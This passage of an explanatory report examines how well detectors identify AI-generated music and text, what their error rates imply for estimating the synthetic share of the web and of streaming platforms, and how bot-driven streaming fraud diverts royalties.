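Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) built a larger and harder test, *MUSEBENCH*, with 361,166 tracks. It contains 19,903 human tracks and 179,224 tracks from ten generators, including Suno and Udio. For eight of the generators, the researchers had software describe each human track and used the descriptions as prompts, so that a detector could not succeed just by recognizing genres. The rest are human tracks remixed by a model, altered copies of AI tracks, and 8,672 human recordings uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010.

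The researchers trained nine detectors on part of the collection and tested two commercial ones without further training. They then retrained the nine with one generator left out, to test whether each could recognize music from a generator it had not been trained on. They also ran the nine from the first round of training on the pre-2010 recordings. Four of the nine show how differently these tests can turn out. ResNet18+Spec, AST and SpecTTTra are neural networks that analyze spectrograms, which are pictures of how a sound's frequencies change over time.

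| Detector | Human tracks flagged, same sources as training | AI tracks missed, known generators | AI tracks missed, hardest unseen generator | Pre-2010 human recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18+Spec | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 71.6% |
| AST | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.4% | 20.2% |
| SpecTTTra | 0.6% | 0.5% | 51.8% | 60.3% |
| Deezer's published method | 2.0% | 2.8% | 97.3% | 5.6% |

The neural networks are nearly perfect in the first two columns, but less reliable on older human recordings and unseen generators. ResNet18+Spec made almost no errors on familiar sources but flagged nearly three-quarters of the older human recordings. Deezer's method flagged few of those, though Liu and colleagues suspect this is partly because it rarely flags anything. It looks for the marks of particular generator designs, so, as expected, it missed almost everything from some generators it had not trained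 on, including 97% of tracks from Lyria RealTime and 93% from Stable Audio Open, but it missed under 2% from Suno. AST does best overall, but it still flagged one in five of the older human recordings.

The networks probably learned properties of the files as well as the music. Du, Li and He (2026) examine this problem in *IncrementDET*, a study of how detectors adapt to new generators. In a common test collection, some generators produce only 10-second clips, and a classifier given only each track's length separated those clips from human tracks without error. SpecTTTra labeled 0.5% of uncut human tracks as AI-generated, but all of them after Du and colleagues cut them to 10 seconds and padded them with silence.

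The two commercial detectors did badly on *MUSEBENCH*, perhaps because its tracks differ from those their makers trained them on. Ircam Amplify flagged 9% of human tracks and missed 29% of AI ones. Resemble AI, mainly a detector of faked voices, flagged 71% of human tracks and missed 35% of AI ones, which is worse than random guessing. Liu and colleagues list its precision as 89.2%, which matches these error rates when there are nine AI tracks for every human one, as in the full collection. At that ratio, flagging every track would give a precision of 90%.

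### Mixed and edited recordings

Most test tracks are entirely human or entirely synthetic, and detectors often misclassify recordings that mix the two. For the remixed tracks in *MUSEBENCH*, 31 professional musicians suggested changes to human compositions, software matched their comments to similar pieces, and a model remixed the music. Deezer's published method missed 37% of these remixes and SpecTTTra missed 34%. ResNet18+Spec missed none, though a detector that flags most unfamiliar human recordings would probably flag unfamiliar remixes too.

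In *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues at Deezer (2026) studied songs in which a machine made only the vocals or only the accompaniment. They took 150 songs with separate recordings of the two parts and imitated AI generation by passing one part through a neural audio codec, which leaves the same kind of peaks as a generator. They then applied a copy of Deezer's published method, trained only on tracks that were entirely human or entirely machine-processed.

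When the accompaniment was synthetic and the singer human, the detector flagged at least 97% of songs, however loud the singer was. When the vocals were synthetic and the accompaniment human, it flagged 12% of songs with quiet vocals, 55% with vocals and accompaniment at equal volume, and 89% with loud vocals. The researchers think the accompaniment affects the result more because percussion dominates the high frequencies that the detector examines. So the same "AI-generated" tag could appear on a song with a real singer and on one with no human performer, while a song with a synthetic voice could go untagged.

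When the researchers separated the vocals from the backing before checking them, the software spread the peaks across both parts, and at equal volume the detector flagged 95% of the human vocals that had accompanied a synthetic backing. They got better results by estimating how much of the sound came from each part at each moment and comparing this with the detector's score. Even then, a human singer over a synthetic backing was hardest to distinguish from a fully synthetic song.

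Ordinary editing of a finished recording can make a detector miss AI-generated work or flag human work as AI-generated. In *MUSEBENCH*, some routine processing barely affected Deezer's published method, but one common kind raised its miss rate above 90%. Dugelay and colleagues designed a version whose score stays the same under one such alteration, so it doesn't have to learn every variation from examples.

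Editing can also make human music look AI-generated. In *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task*, Moroşanu, Cecan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to separate AI versions of songs from edited human versions of the same songs, all collected from YouTube. On songs that were not in its training data, the detector wrongly labeled 28% of ten-second clips from edited human versions as AI-generated. Combining the clips from each video raised balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on the two classes) to 81%. The test covered only 97 videos, but remixes, covers and re-encoded files like these are a large part of what people upload.

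### New generators

A detector can learn a new generator once somebody has collected examples of its output. Du and colleagues introduced twelve music generators to each detector one at a time. Before introducing each generator, they measured how much of its music the detector already caught, and afterward they measured how well the detector handled every generator introduced so far. They equalized the loudness and sampling rate of all tracks and used five seconds of each, which removes most clues unrelated to the music.

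The paper's own detector, IncrementDET, passes each track through a large, fixed music model and adds a small classifier for each generator. The thresholds allow 5% of human tracks to be flagged. IncrementDET caught an average of 57.2% of a generator's tracks before that generator was added, and 97.2% of tracks across all twelve generators after the last was added. SpecTTTra, retrained from scratch at each step on all data collected so far, caught 27.4% beforehand and 81.4% at the end. With only 25 tracks from a new generator, IncrementDET reached 93.2%.

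A detector usually recognizes output from a new generator better if it was trained on output from one with a similar design. Researchers trained IncrementDET on eleven music generators at a time and tested it on the twelfth. It caught at least 80% of tracks from eight of the twelve generators, but an average of 15% from the other four, DiffRhythm 1, DiffRhythm 2, Mureka and Suno. Suno and Mureka are commercial services that anyone can use to make songs.

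SpecTTTra detected Suno tracks far better in one test than in another. With Suno left out of its training, it missed 0.8% of Suno tracks in *MUSEBENCH* and wrongly flagged 0.9% of human ones. In the test by Du and colleagues, it missed 65.5% of Suno tracks, even with a false-positive rate of 5%. *MUSEBENCH* used older versions of Suno and mostly songs with vocals, and it left more of the audio intact, while Du and colleagues used newer versions and only instrumental music. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

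### False alarms from adding tests

IncrementDET flags a track if any of its classifiers does, and each new generator adds a classifier. This raises the chance that a human track is wrongly flagged, just as releasing more songs raises a musician's chance of having at least one wrongly flagged. If 12 independent classifiers each wrongly flagged 5% of human tracks, together they would wrongly flag 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

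The Šidák correction, a standard formula for multiple tests, works backwards from the overall rate. To keep it at α with m tests, each test may have a false-positive rate of

1 − (1 − α)^(1/m)

For 12 tests and an overall rate of 5%, that is 1 − 0.95^(1/12), about 0.43% each. For 50 tests it is about 0.1%.

Du and colleagues found that without the correction, the detector's false-positive rate rose from 3.8% with one generator to 33.6% with twelve. Independent errors would have produced a rate of 46%, but the classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. With the correction, the rate stayed between 3.2% and 4.3%. It was higher, from 5.5% to 7.9%, on human music from two sources not used to set the thresholds, so the correction did not fully protect musicians whose work was unfamiliar to the detector.

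The tradeoff was a lower detection rate for the generators that are hardest to recognize. The average rate fell only from 99.8% to 97.2%, but the rate for Suno fell from 99.5% to 82.5%. As the number of generators grows, a platform has to choose between flagging more human music and missing more of the synthetic music that is hardest to identify.

Stricter tests also need more human music to set their thresholds. At 0.43%, about nine of the researchers' 2,000 human calibration tracks lie above each threshold. Deezer states an overall rate of 1 in 10,000 for its tool. If twelve tests together were held to that rate, each could wrongly flag only about 1 human track in 120,000. A platform would need several times 120,000 tracks that it knows are human to set such a threshold reliably.

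### Synthetic tracks in the human reference set

It is getting harder to know which tracks are human, because some of the platforms where Du and colleagues collected human music also accept AI-generated uploads. In an early check, their classifiers gave suspiciously high AI scores to a group of supposedly human tracks from Jamendo, a site for independent musicians. Release dates, formulaic titles and account registration dates pointed to uploaders whose music was probably generated. After the researchers removed 32 of these tracks, the detection rate for Suno at a 5% false-positive rate rose from 47.3% to 84.9%.

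A few mislabeled tracks can matter this much because the threshold depends only on the highest-scoring tracks labeled human. If nine of 2,000 tracks may score above it, nine hidden Suno songs are enough to use up that allowance. The threshold then has to rise to the level of Suno's own music, and Suno songs start to pass as human. Average measures of accuracy hardly change, since nearly all of the human scores stay the same.

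Contamination also makes a good detector's false-positive rate look higher than it is, because the tester counts each hidden AI track it correctly flags as a mistake. Using the detector to screen the reference tracks would remove these hidden AI tracks, but it would also remove the human tracks that the detector misjudges. Du and colleagues avoided some of this by using evidence about the accounts, which doesn't depend on the sound.

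Testing only on old work, as the last section suggested, guarantees that the work is human, but the results may not apply to new work. Some detectors flagged most of the pre-2010 recordings in *MUSEBENCH*, but that test doesn't measure how they would treat human music recorded this year. New music would be more relevant, but a "human" sample of it is more likely to contain synthetic tracks as the synthetic share of uploads rises. At a share of 90%, a sample drawn from the unflagged pool in the last section's example would be 31% synthetic. Du and colleagues recommend that a platform set its thresholds on tracks from its own catalogue, so it would need recent recordings whose origin it can establish in some other way.

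### Text detectors

Generated text has no counterpart to the peaks in generated audio, but the best commercial detectors do well on it too. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared three commercial detectors with RoBERTa, an older open-source one. They tested them on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, résumés and reviews, and on matching passages written by four language models.

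Pangram wrongly flagged no human novels, résumés or blogs, and its highest false-positive rate was 0.75%, on restaurant reviews. GPTZero and OriginalityAI had false-positive rates of at most 1% on longer texts and 1% to 2.4% on reviews. RoBERTa flagged 31% to 78% of human passages, depending on the genre. Pangram missed at most 2% of AI passages in any combination of genre and model, OriginalityAI less than 5% and GPTZero 7%. Reviews were the hardest texts to classify and also the shortest, with product reviews averaging around 80 words.

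These figures slightly overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds separately for each genre, using the same passages they tested. Pangram's best threshold was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, on a scale from 0 to 1. A site with both kinds of text would need to know the genre of each passage to use the best threshold. For longer passages, though, Pangram's error rates stayed near zero at other thresholds.

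Jabarian and Imas chose each threshold to maximize the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. By the cost formula in the last section, this is the best choice for a half-synthetic collection if a wrong flag and a miss do equal harm. At a synthetic share of 90%, it is best only if a wrong flag does nine times as much harm as a miss. They also compared the detectors under a cap on the false-positive rate, which avoids these assumptions about share and harm. With a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram kept a high detection rate.

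The research group Epoch AI ran a similar test on the versions of three detectors available in June 2026. It used 495 human passages from before 2022, each about 500 words long, with five by each of 99 established authors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-generated, while Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. All three detectors caught at least 99% of the passages that recent models wrote from a short, plain prompt.

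When the models imitated a particular author's style, the miss rates rose to 10% for Pangram, 11% for GPTZero and 18% for Originality.ai. In scientific writing they were between 24% and 29%. This fits the theory, since closer imitation reduces the distance between the two sources. Imitation is also an ordinary use of a model, for example to get a draft that sounds like one's own writing.

A detector that wrongly flags none of 495 human passages could still have a false-positive rate of 0.6%. At that rate, it would have about a 5% chance of this result if the passages were independent. The uncertainty is greater here because each author wrote five of the passages. On a site that receives 10,000 human texts a day, a rate of 0.6% would mean 60 wrong flags a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 independent human works with no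 wrong flags.

Good results on well-known authors may not carry over to other writers either. Schnell points out that there is no single distribution of human writing, so a test result describes how a detector performs on the population tested. The study of edited manuscripts by non-native writers, in which false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, covered a very different population from Epoch AI's bloggers, novelists and scientists.

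### How well people do

Most people do far worse than the better detectors. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* collected 34 estimates of human accuracy from 30 studies. Only eight were clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. These were all three estimates for voices, three of the seven for images, and two of the 24 for text.

Deezer and the polling company Ipsos ran a blind listening test with 9,000 people, and Du and colleagues report that 97% could not distinguish fully AI-generated music from human music. Whether this is worse than guessing depends on the scoring. For example, if listeners had to judge all three of three tracks correctly to pass, 87.5% of people who guessed would fail.

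Judgments only somewhat better than chance are of little use where synthetic work is common. In one study in the review, 63 university lecturers recognized 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. If 90% of a collection were synthetic, a text that one of these lecturers judged to be human would still have about an 86% chance of being synthetic. For a text judged human by the 95% detector from the last section, the chance was 31%.

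In another study in the review, people warned that their conversation partner might be an AI identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those not warned. The study had only 21 participants, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A warning may help people notice clues, and it may also make them more likely to answer "AI", which would raise their accuracy on AI partners and lower it on human ones.

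Some people are much better than average at recognizing AI-generated text. eSchool News (2025) describes an experiment that compared five text detectors with five people who had long experience of both generative AI and language work, such as teachers, writers and editors. Pangram, which identified 99.3% of the AI-written articles, was the only detector to outperform all five people. Such people could help with appeals, but as Jabarian and Imas remark, there are far too few of them to read everything that needs checking.

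### From a test set to a platform

Testers choose what share of a test set is synthetic, so a detector's precision on that set does not carry over to a platform with a different share. They also choose how many works to take from each generator, which affects the miss rate. In *MUSEBENCH*, Ircam Amplify missed none of the Suno tracks but 93% of the tracks from Riffusion, an older open model. Its overall miss rate of 29% is an average over ten generators in the proportions that Liu and colleagues picked. On a platform where 95% of synthetic uploads came from Suno and 5% from Riffusion, it would miss about 5% of them. With those proportions reversed, it would miss about 89%, even if the overall share of synthetic uploads stayed the same.

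The detector itself can change those proportions. If a platform removes or labels what it catches, some uploaders will switch to a generator whose output it misses, and others will stop uploading. The miss rate among the remaining synthetic works will then rise, even if the rate for each generator stays the same. No fixed test set can reproduce this, because its songs predate the detector.

Detectors change too, and Epoch AI warns that their makers can update them without notice. Jabarian and Imas expect their own results to go out of date, and recommend regular public audits, like bank stress tests, so that institutions can reset their thresholds. To run such an audit, a platform would need a fresh sample of its own uploads and a way to establish the origin of each one without relying on the detector under test.

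## How the synthetic share of a platform is measured

Most published figures for a platform's synthetic share, including Deezer's for new music, start as a count of the items a detector flagged, because platforms rarely know the origin of every item in a fresh sample of uploads. Such a sample would let them measure the share directly. Estimating the share from flags is circular, because the probability that a flagged item is synthetic depends on the share.

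Testing a detector on older work known to be human gives researchers its false-positive rate, one of the two rates they need to estimate the synthetic share. The other, the detection rate, is harder to measure because it requires works known to be synthetic. Researchers usually generate these from their own prompts rather than collecting them from the people who upload songs or publish web pages.

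### From flags to a share

Suppose a detector flags a fraction q of a batch. With s, d and f as before,

q = sd + (1 − s)f

Solving for s gives

s = (q − f) / (d − f)

If a detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 48% of uploads, the estimated synthetic share is (48 − 1)/(95 − 1), or 50%. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

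The formula gives no answer when d equals f, because a detector that flags both kinds of work equally often gives no information about the mixture. If q is lower than f, the estimate is negative, which means the assumed error rates don't fit the batch.

In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) apply the method to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test detected 94.1% of infections and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. But a false-positive rate based on only 32 people is imprecise, and the standard error of the corrected prevalence is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. The method also needs error rates that hold for the population under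 study, and Edwards and colleagues think the lack of suitable rates is perhaps the largest barrier to using it.

### What happens when the error rates are wrong

An error in the false-positive rate f shifts the estimated share by roughly (1 − s)/(d − f) times the size of the error, where s is the synthetic share and d is the detection rate. An error in d shifts the estimate by roughly s/(d − f) times the size of the error. Errors in the false-positive rate therefore matter most when synthetic work is rare, and errors in the detection rate matter most when it is common.

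A platform may believe that its detector catches 95% of synthetic uploads and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, when it really flags 2% of human ones. If 1% of uploads are synthetic, the detector flags 0.95% of all uploads correctly and 1.98% wrongly, 2.93% in total. Correcting for the assumed rates gives an estimate of (2.93 − 1)/(95 − 1), or about 2.1%, which is about twice the true share. If 90% of uploads are synthetic, the same mistake gives an estimate of 90.1%.

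Now suppose the false-positive rate is 1% after all, but the detector catches only 70% of synthetic uploads, perhaps because many uploaders have moved to a generator whose output it often misses. If 90% of uploads are synthetic, the detector flags 63.1% of all uploads, and the formula gives a share of 66%.

| True synthetic share | Estimate if f is really 2%, not 1% | Estimate if d is really 70%, not 95% |
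|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 36.7% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 66.1% |

In the bottom right-hand case, the estimate omits about 2,400 synthetic items per 10,000 uploads. The platform would also calculate that 9% of its unflagged pool is synthetic, when the true figure is 73%. It could not detect the mistake from the number of flags, because even if the false-positive rate is known to be exactly 1%, a flagged share of 63.1% is consistent with any true share from 63% (if the detector misses nothing) to 100% (if it misses 37% of synthetic items).

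Some researchers report only the lower end of that range. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) study papers on the preprint server arXiv and estimate the detector's false-positive rate from papers posted from 2020 to 2022. They assume the detector misses a negligible number of machine-written papers. If it misses some, the true share is higher than their figure.

### A corrected estimate for the crawlable web

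The most thorough attempt at a corrected share is the October 2026 study by Visokay and colleagues, which used 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. The team ranked the sites in each snapshot by PageRank, which scores a site by how many well-linked sites link to it. They took all of the roughly 900 highest-ranked sites and random samples from five lower tiers, about half a million different sites over the whole period. The study counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, because detectors are unreliable on shorter texts.

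Open Pangram, a free version of the commercial detector, scored every page. The researchers also ran Binoculars, which relies on perplexity, on pages with English text. They used the 30 snapshots from before 2022 to measure false-positive rates, which varied with the kind of page. Among English pages in those snapshots, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 5.2% on .com sites and 2.2% on .edu sites, while Binoculars wrongly flagged 3.0% on .com and 4.9% on .edu. To check that these flags were errors, the researchers ran a newer commercial version, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

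Detection rates had to come from benchmark collections, where Open Pangram's rate on English text ranged from 66% to 100%. Open Pangram had been trained on some of the texts in one collection. Excluding those texts lowered its average rate on fully AI-generated English text from 90% to 72.5%, and the researchers calculate that including them would have understated the synthetic share of the web by about 20%. In other languages, it caught only 36% of machine-written texts. That figure is based on models from 2023, and more than half of the non-English pages in the sample are in languages that none of the test collections cover.

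The researchers sorted pages by language, length, centrality and type of domain. Their statistical model in effect applies the Rogan–Gladen correction within each combination of these traits, then weights each result by the number of such pages in the snapshot. In August 2026, 23.6% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

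| Pages, August 2026 | Estimated share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |
| Most central sites | 11.6% |

Because of these gaps, a flag is more likely to be wrong in some parts of the web than in others. Given Open Pangram's 72.5% detection rate and its false-positive rates on old English pages, about 15% of its flags on .com pages would be wrong, compared with about 43% on .gov pages, even though its false-positive rate is lower on .gov, at 3.4%.

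The two least central tiers of sites hold about 70% of pages and account for 79% of the growth since December 2021. A person who followed links at random would spend about 30% of their time on the most central tier, where the synthetic share is lowest. The synthetic share of pages therefore overstates how much synthetic content people are likely to come across.

### How far the 24% depends on assumptions

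The interval of 22.9% to 24.4% covers only part of the uncertainty. Visokay and colleagues had to make an assumption about how the detectors' error rates changed after 2021, because no later page is certain to be human. Their model allows the rates to shift once and then holds them constant. Fifteen versions of the model that share this assumption and let the synthetic share change over time give estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version with no shift gives 27.7% but fits the data much worse.

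A pilot on a small subsample let the false-positive rate drift a little with every snapshot. Its estimates for the latest snapshots ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift was allowed, and the share declined toward the end. The data were not enough to distinguish this version from the main one. If Open Pangram flags more pages each year, the web may contain more machine text, or human pages may increasingly resemble machine text, and the flags look the same in both cases. A large rise since 2022 is hard to attribute to detector error alone, but the acceleration to 8.1 points a year depends on the assumption that the error rates changed only once.

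The second detector, Binoculars, was supposed to help with this but did little. In benchmarks, it had caught between 34% and 73% of AI-written or AI-edited English text. On the web, it flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged, and in the fitted model its results are close to uninformative. Its benchmark detection rate did not carry over to web pages, and it is uncertain how well Open Pangram's did. Non-English pages had no second detector, and their estimated synthetic share ranges from 13% to 18% across versions of the model.

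Word and punctuation counts offer a check that doesn't require classifying individual pages. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the Pew Research Center counted features that models favor on pages published after ChatGPT's release. Em dashes rose from about 6 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11 in early 2026, and use of a list of typical AI words, such as "delve" and "tapestry", more than doubled. These increases are evidence that AI-written text became more common, but they can't show by how much, because people also pick up the habits of the text they read.

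### Why other counts differ

Four other studies give figures from 9% to 50%. The Pew researchers ran Open Pangram on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) took the oldest saved copy of each page in a sample from the Internet Archive and ran Pangram on its longest paragraph. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), by the marketing firm Graphite, averaged the results of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks on 55,400 English articles with a publication date. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) ran Pangram on 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers.

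| Study | Items counted | What counts as AI | Corrected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Existing pages, all languages, August 2026 | Written or edited by a model | Yes | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Existing English pages, July 2026 | Written or substantially edited by a model | No | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The subset dated after ChatGPT's release | Same | No | 35% |
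| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, mid-2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | No | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Mostly AI-generated | No | 50% |
| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | AI-generated or mixed | No | 9% |

The age of the pages makes the largest difference to the measured share, because much of the web is too old to be synthetic. Using the same detector and threshold for both, Pew researchers found signs of AI in 10% of all pages and 35% of those published since ChatGPT's release. The 35% may not represent all recent pages. Pew reports that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those that do are probably more often articles and blog posts than shop listings or contact pages. Graphite went further and kept only articles, which are cheap to produce in bulk to attract search traffic.

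Whether mixed articles count as synthetic affects the measured share more in some samples than in others. Pangram labeled 5.2% of newspaper articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, so counting only fully synthetic articles would reduce the headline figure of 9.1% to little more than half. Among Graphite's articles, mixed work was rare. GPTZero put 6.4% in its "Mixed" class, and Pangram found AI-assisted text in 1.9%. Either these programs seldom detect a writer's careful use of AI, or most of these articles come straight from a model.

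The effect of correcting for detector errors depends heavily on how many AI-generated articles the detectors miss. Graphite's three detectors had false-positive rates between 1.4% and 1.8% on articles published before ChatGPT, and they missed an average of 1.1% of the articles that Graphite generated as a test. With these rates, the formula lowers the estimated AI-generated share of new articles from 49.9% to 49.6%. But Graphite generated its test articles with one fixed set of instructions. When Epoch AI had models imitate particular authors, Pangram and GPTZero missed 10% to 11% of the texts. A detection rate of 90% would put the true share at about 55%. Whether machines now write most new articles therefore depends on the miss rate for real articles, which nobody has measured.

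The newspaper study shows how a tiny false-positive rate can matter. Pangram's developers, two of whom co-authored the study, report a rate of 0.001% on news, while Jabarian and Imas found 0.08%. Even the higher rate would account for only about 150 of the roughly 17,000 flagged newspaper articles. Russell and colleagues also checked 44,803 opinion pieces published by three leading national papers since August 2022, and Pangram labeled 0.11% of them, about 50 pieces, as fully AI-generated. The lower rate would explain less than one of these, and the higher rate about 36.

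### The gap between Pew's figure and the corrected one

Pew's 10% is harder to reconcile with the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages, because both estimates use Common Crawl and the same open detector and are only a month apart. Missed AI pages explain part of the gap. Pew's setup flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Taking that as the false positive rate, the corrected share is 12.6% if the setup catches 72.5% of AI pages and 18% if it catches half. The setup would have to miss about 72% of AI pages for correction alone to raise the share to 32.8%.

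The two teams also fed the detector different text and set different thresholds. Visokay and colleagues stripped out menus and other boilerplate and dropped pages with little text left, which removed about 42% of all captures. They calculate that without these steps their detector would flag between 13% and 19% of English pages. That range is above Pew's 10%, although they describe it as bracketing that figure. The remaining gap probably comes from the thresholds. The Pew team chose a threshold that made Open Pangram's results match those of the commercial Pangram 3.3. It flagged 1% of old pages, compared with 4.5% in the other study, which suggests that it was considerably stricter.

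The Pew team compared the two Pangram models on 62,370 pages and found 96% agreement. That figure overstates how consistent the models are, because two detectors that pass nearly everything will agree on most pages by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61. If the two models flagged about the same number of pages, each passed more than a third of the pages the other flagged.

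All five studies use a Pangram model, and three use nothing else. The agreement between Pew and Dolezal and colleagues, who both estimate 35%, is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Their figures also describe different periods. Visokay and colleagues tested how often two Pangram models miss the same texts. On a benchmark, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that Open Pangram missed and 4% of those that Open Pangram caught. But Graphite's other two detectors showed a trend similar to Pangram's on its articles, which is the best evidence that the rise is not specific to one company's detector.

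The studies' findings also differ on the direction of recent change. Graphite finds that the AI share of new articles reached 49.6% in early 2025 and has stayed near half since, which it attributes to such articles performing poorly in search. Visokay and colleagues find that the AI share of existing pages has grown faster over the same period. If new pages were steadily half synthetic and replaced old ones at a constant rate, the overall share would rise toward half more and more slowly. The faster growth could come from other kinds of page, such as shop and company sites, from owners using AI to rewrite old text, or from the assumption about error rates. The plateau in Graphite's data could hide growth if detectors miss more of what newer models write.

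### Where synthetic content is a majority

None of the surfaces these researchers measured has a clear synthetic majority overall. New English articles come closest, at about half. Deezer's own detector has flagged more than half of the platform's uploads as synthetic on its busiest days. The share is well over half in some parts of the newspaper business. Pangram flagged 81% of the weather reports in papers owned by Advance Publications as AI-generated or mixed, and 68% of science and technology articles in Boone Newsmedia's papers.

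Synthetic text is a minority on the web as a whole, on English pages, on newly archived pages and in American newspapers. Its share was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Visokay and colleagues find more AI text on English pages than on others, but Russell and colleagues find it in 8% of English newspaper articles and 31% of those in other languages, mostly Spanish. Suspecting that machine translation was setting off the detector, they translated 300 articles into 12 languages, but the scores usually fell.

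A platform can't assume that one of these figures matches its own base rate. Common Crawl does not reach pages behind a login or inside an app, which leaves out much of social media, and the 500-character minimum excludes single comments, posts and reviews. Detectors have the least evidence on text this short, so even a platform with full access to its own data would have trouble measuring its synthetic share by counting the items a detector flags.

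## Music streaming, where AI tracks have passed half of new uploads

Music streaming avoids some of these difficulties. A service receives each song as a complete recording, usually several minutes long, and can run a detector on it the day it arrives. Deezer has done this since January 2025, when it found that about 10% of its daily uploads were AI-generated. The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) reports that the share rose to 18% in April 2025, 34% that November, 44% in April 2026 and more than half in June.

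Deezer reported that AI tracks passed 50% of uploads on peak days in June and averaged 90,000 a day over the month. On June 11, Deezer (2026) was still reporting 75,000 AI tracks a day, or 44% of deliveries, which leaves about 95,000 other tracks a day. If that number held, AI tracks averaged just under half of uploads in June. In January 2025, the AI share was 10%, which would have been about 10,000 tracks a day alongside 95,000 human tracks, so the number of AI tracks uploaded each day has probably grown about ninefold since then.

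Deezer's running totals are harder to reconcile. It counted 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025 and 42 million by the end of August 2026. That leaves 28.6 million for the first eight months of 2026, or about 118,000 a day, well above the 90,000 a day reported for June. Deezer may have found many AI tracks already in its catalogue, or the two totals may count different things.

Tidal, a smaller service owned by Jack Dorsey's company Block, reports similar numbers. According to *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks* (Houghton, 2026), 43% of the tracks delivered to Tidal over 90 days this autumn were wholly AI-generated. The share was above 60% on November 6, so a single day can be far from the average. Tidal expects to reject 80,000 to 85,000 tracks a day under a ban that starts on December 9, which implies about 190,000 deliveries a day, close to Deezer's total. Tidal uses a different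 detector, from the French company Ircam Amplify. Many songs go to several services at once, so the two detectors have probably checked much the same uploads and reached similar results, but they could still miss the same AI tracks. Tidal attributes 94% of its flagged tracks to one generator, Suno, but that figure leaves out any AI tracks its detector missed.

### How fake streams earn royalties

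Streaming services pool royalties and divide them by each track's share of streams, so a song that nobody plays earns nothing. Fake plays can therefore divert money from legitimate creators, as the law firm Venable points out in *Fraud and the Collapse of Scarcity* (2026).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a service has €1 million to pay out for a month with 250 million real streams, or 0.4 cents a stream. Someone then adds 10 million fake streams. The pool stays the same size, so the rate falls to about 0.385 cents, and the fraudster collects about €38,000 that would otherwise have gone to other musicians. About 700 accounts playing three-minute songs around the clock would produce that many streams. At €12 a month each, the accounts would cost €8,400.

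Ten million fake plays of one unknown song would attract attention, but spread over 10,000 songs they come to an unremarkable 1,000 each. Producing that many songs used to be the hard part of this scheme, and music generators have made it easy. According to Venable, a North Carolina musician pleaded guilty in 2026 to a fraud of this kind, which used bots to play several hundred thousand AI-generated songs billions of times and collected more than $8 million in royalties. That is very roughly 10,000 plays per song.

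AI tracks get 1 to 3% of all streams on Deezer. If fraud still accounts for 85% of those streams, the highest share Deezer reported for 2025, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

The 85% is a share of streams, though it is easily mistaken for a share of tracks. The Next Web's headline calls most of the AI music uploaded to Deezer fraud, and Deezer itself considers it evident that fraud is the main purpose of these uploads. Tidal's data make that doubtful. Of the 27 million tracks Tidal has tagged as AI-generated, 96% had no plays in three months, so they can't have earned anything there. Some may belong to people running fake plays on other services, and others are probably songs by hobbyists.

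### What a flag does to a track on Deezer

Deezer began tagging AI music for listeners in June 2025. It tags albums rather than single tracks, which it says reduces errors, presumably because one wrongly flagged track won't get an album tagged if the other nine aren't flagged. But Wendel reports 14 million tagged albums, about one for every three flagged tracks, so many of them must be singles or very short releases, with few or no other tracks to offset a wrong flag.

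Deezer keeps tracks flagged as AI-generated out of its recommendations, editorial playlists and charts, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter* (2026), which carries a Reuters interview with Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier. Flagged tracks can still earn royalties from real listeners. Deezer withholds payment only for streams it judges to be manipulated, including streams of human music.

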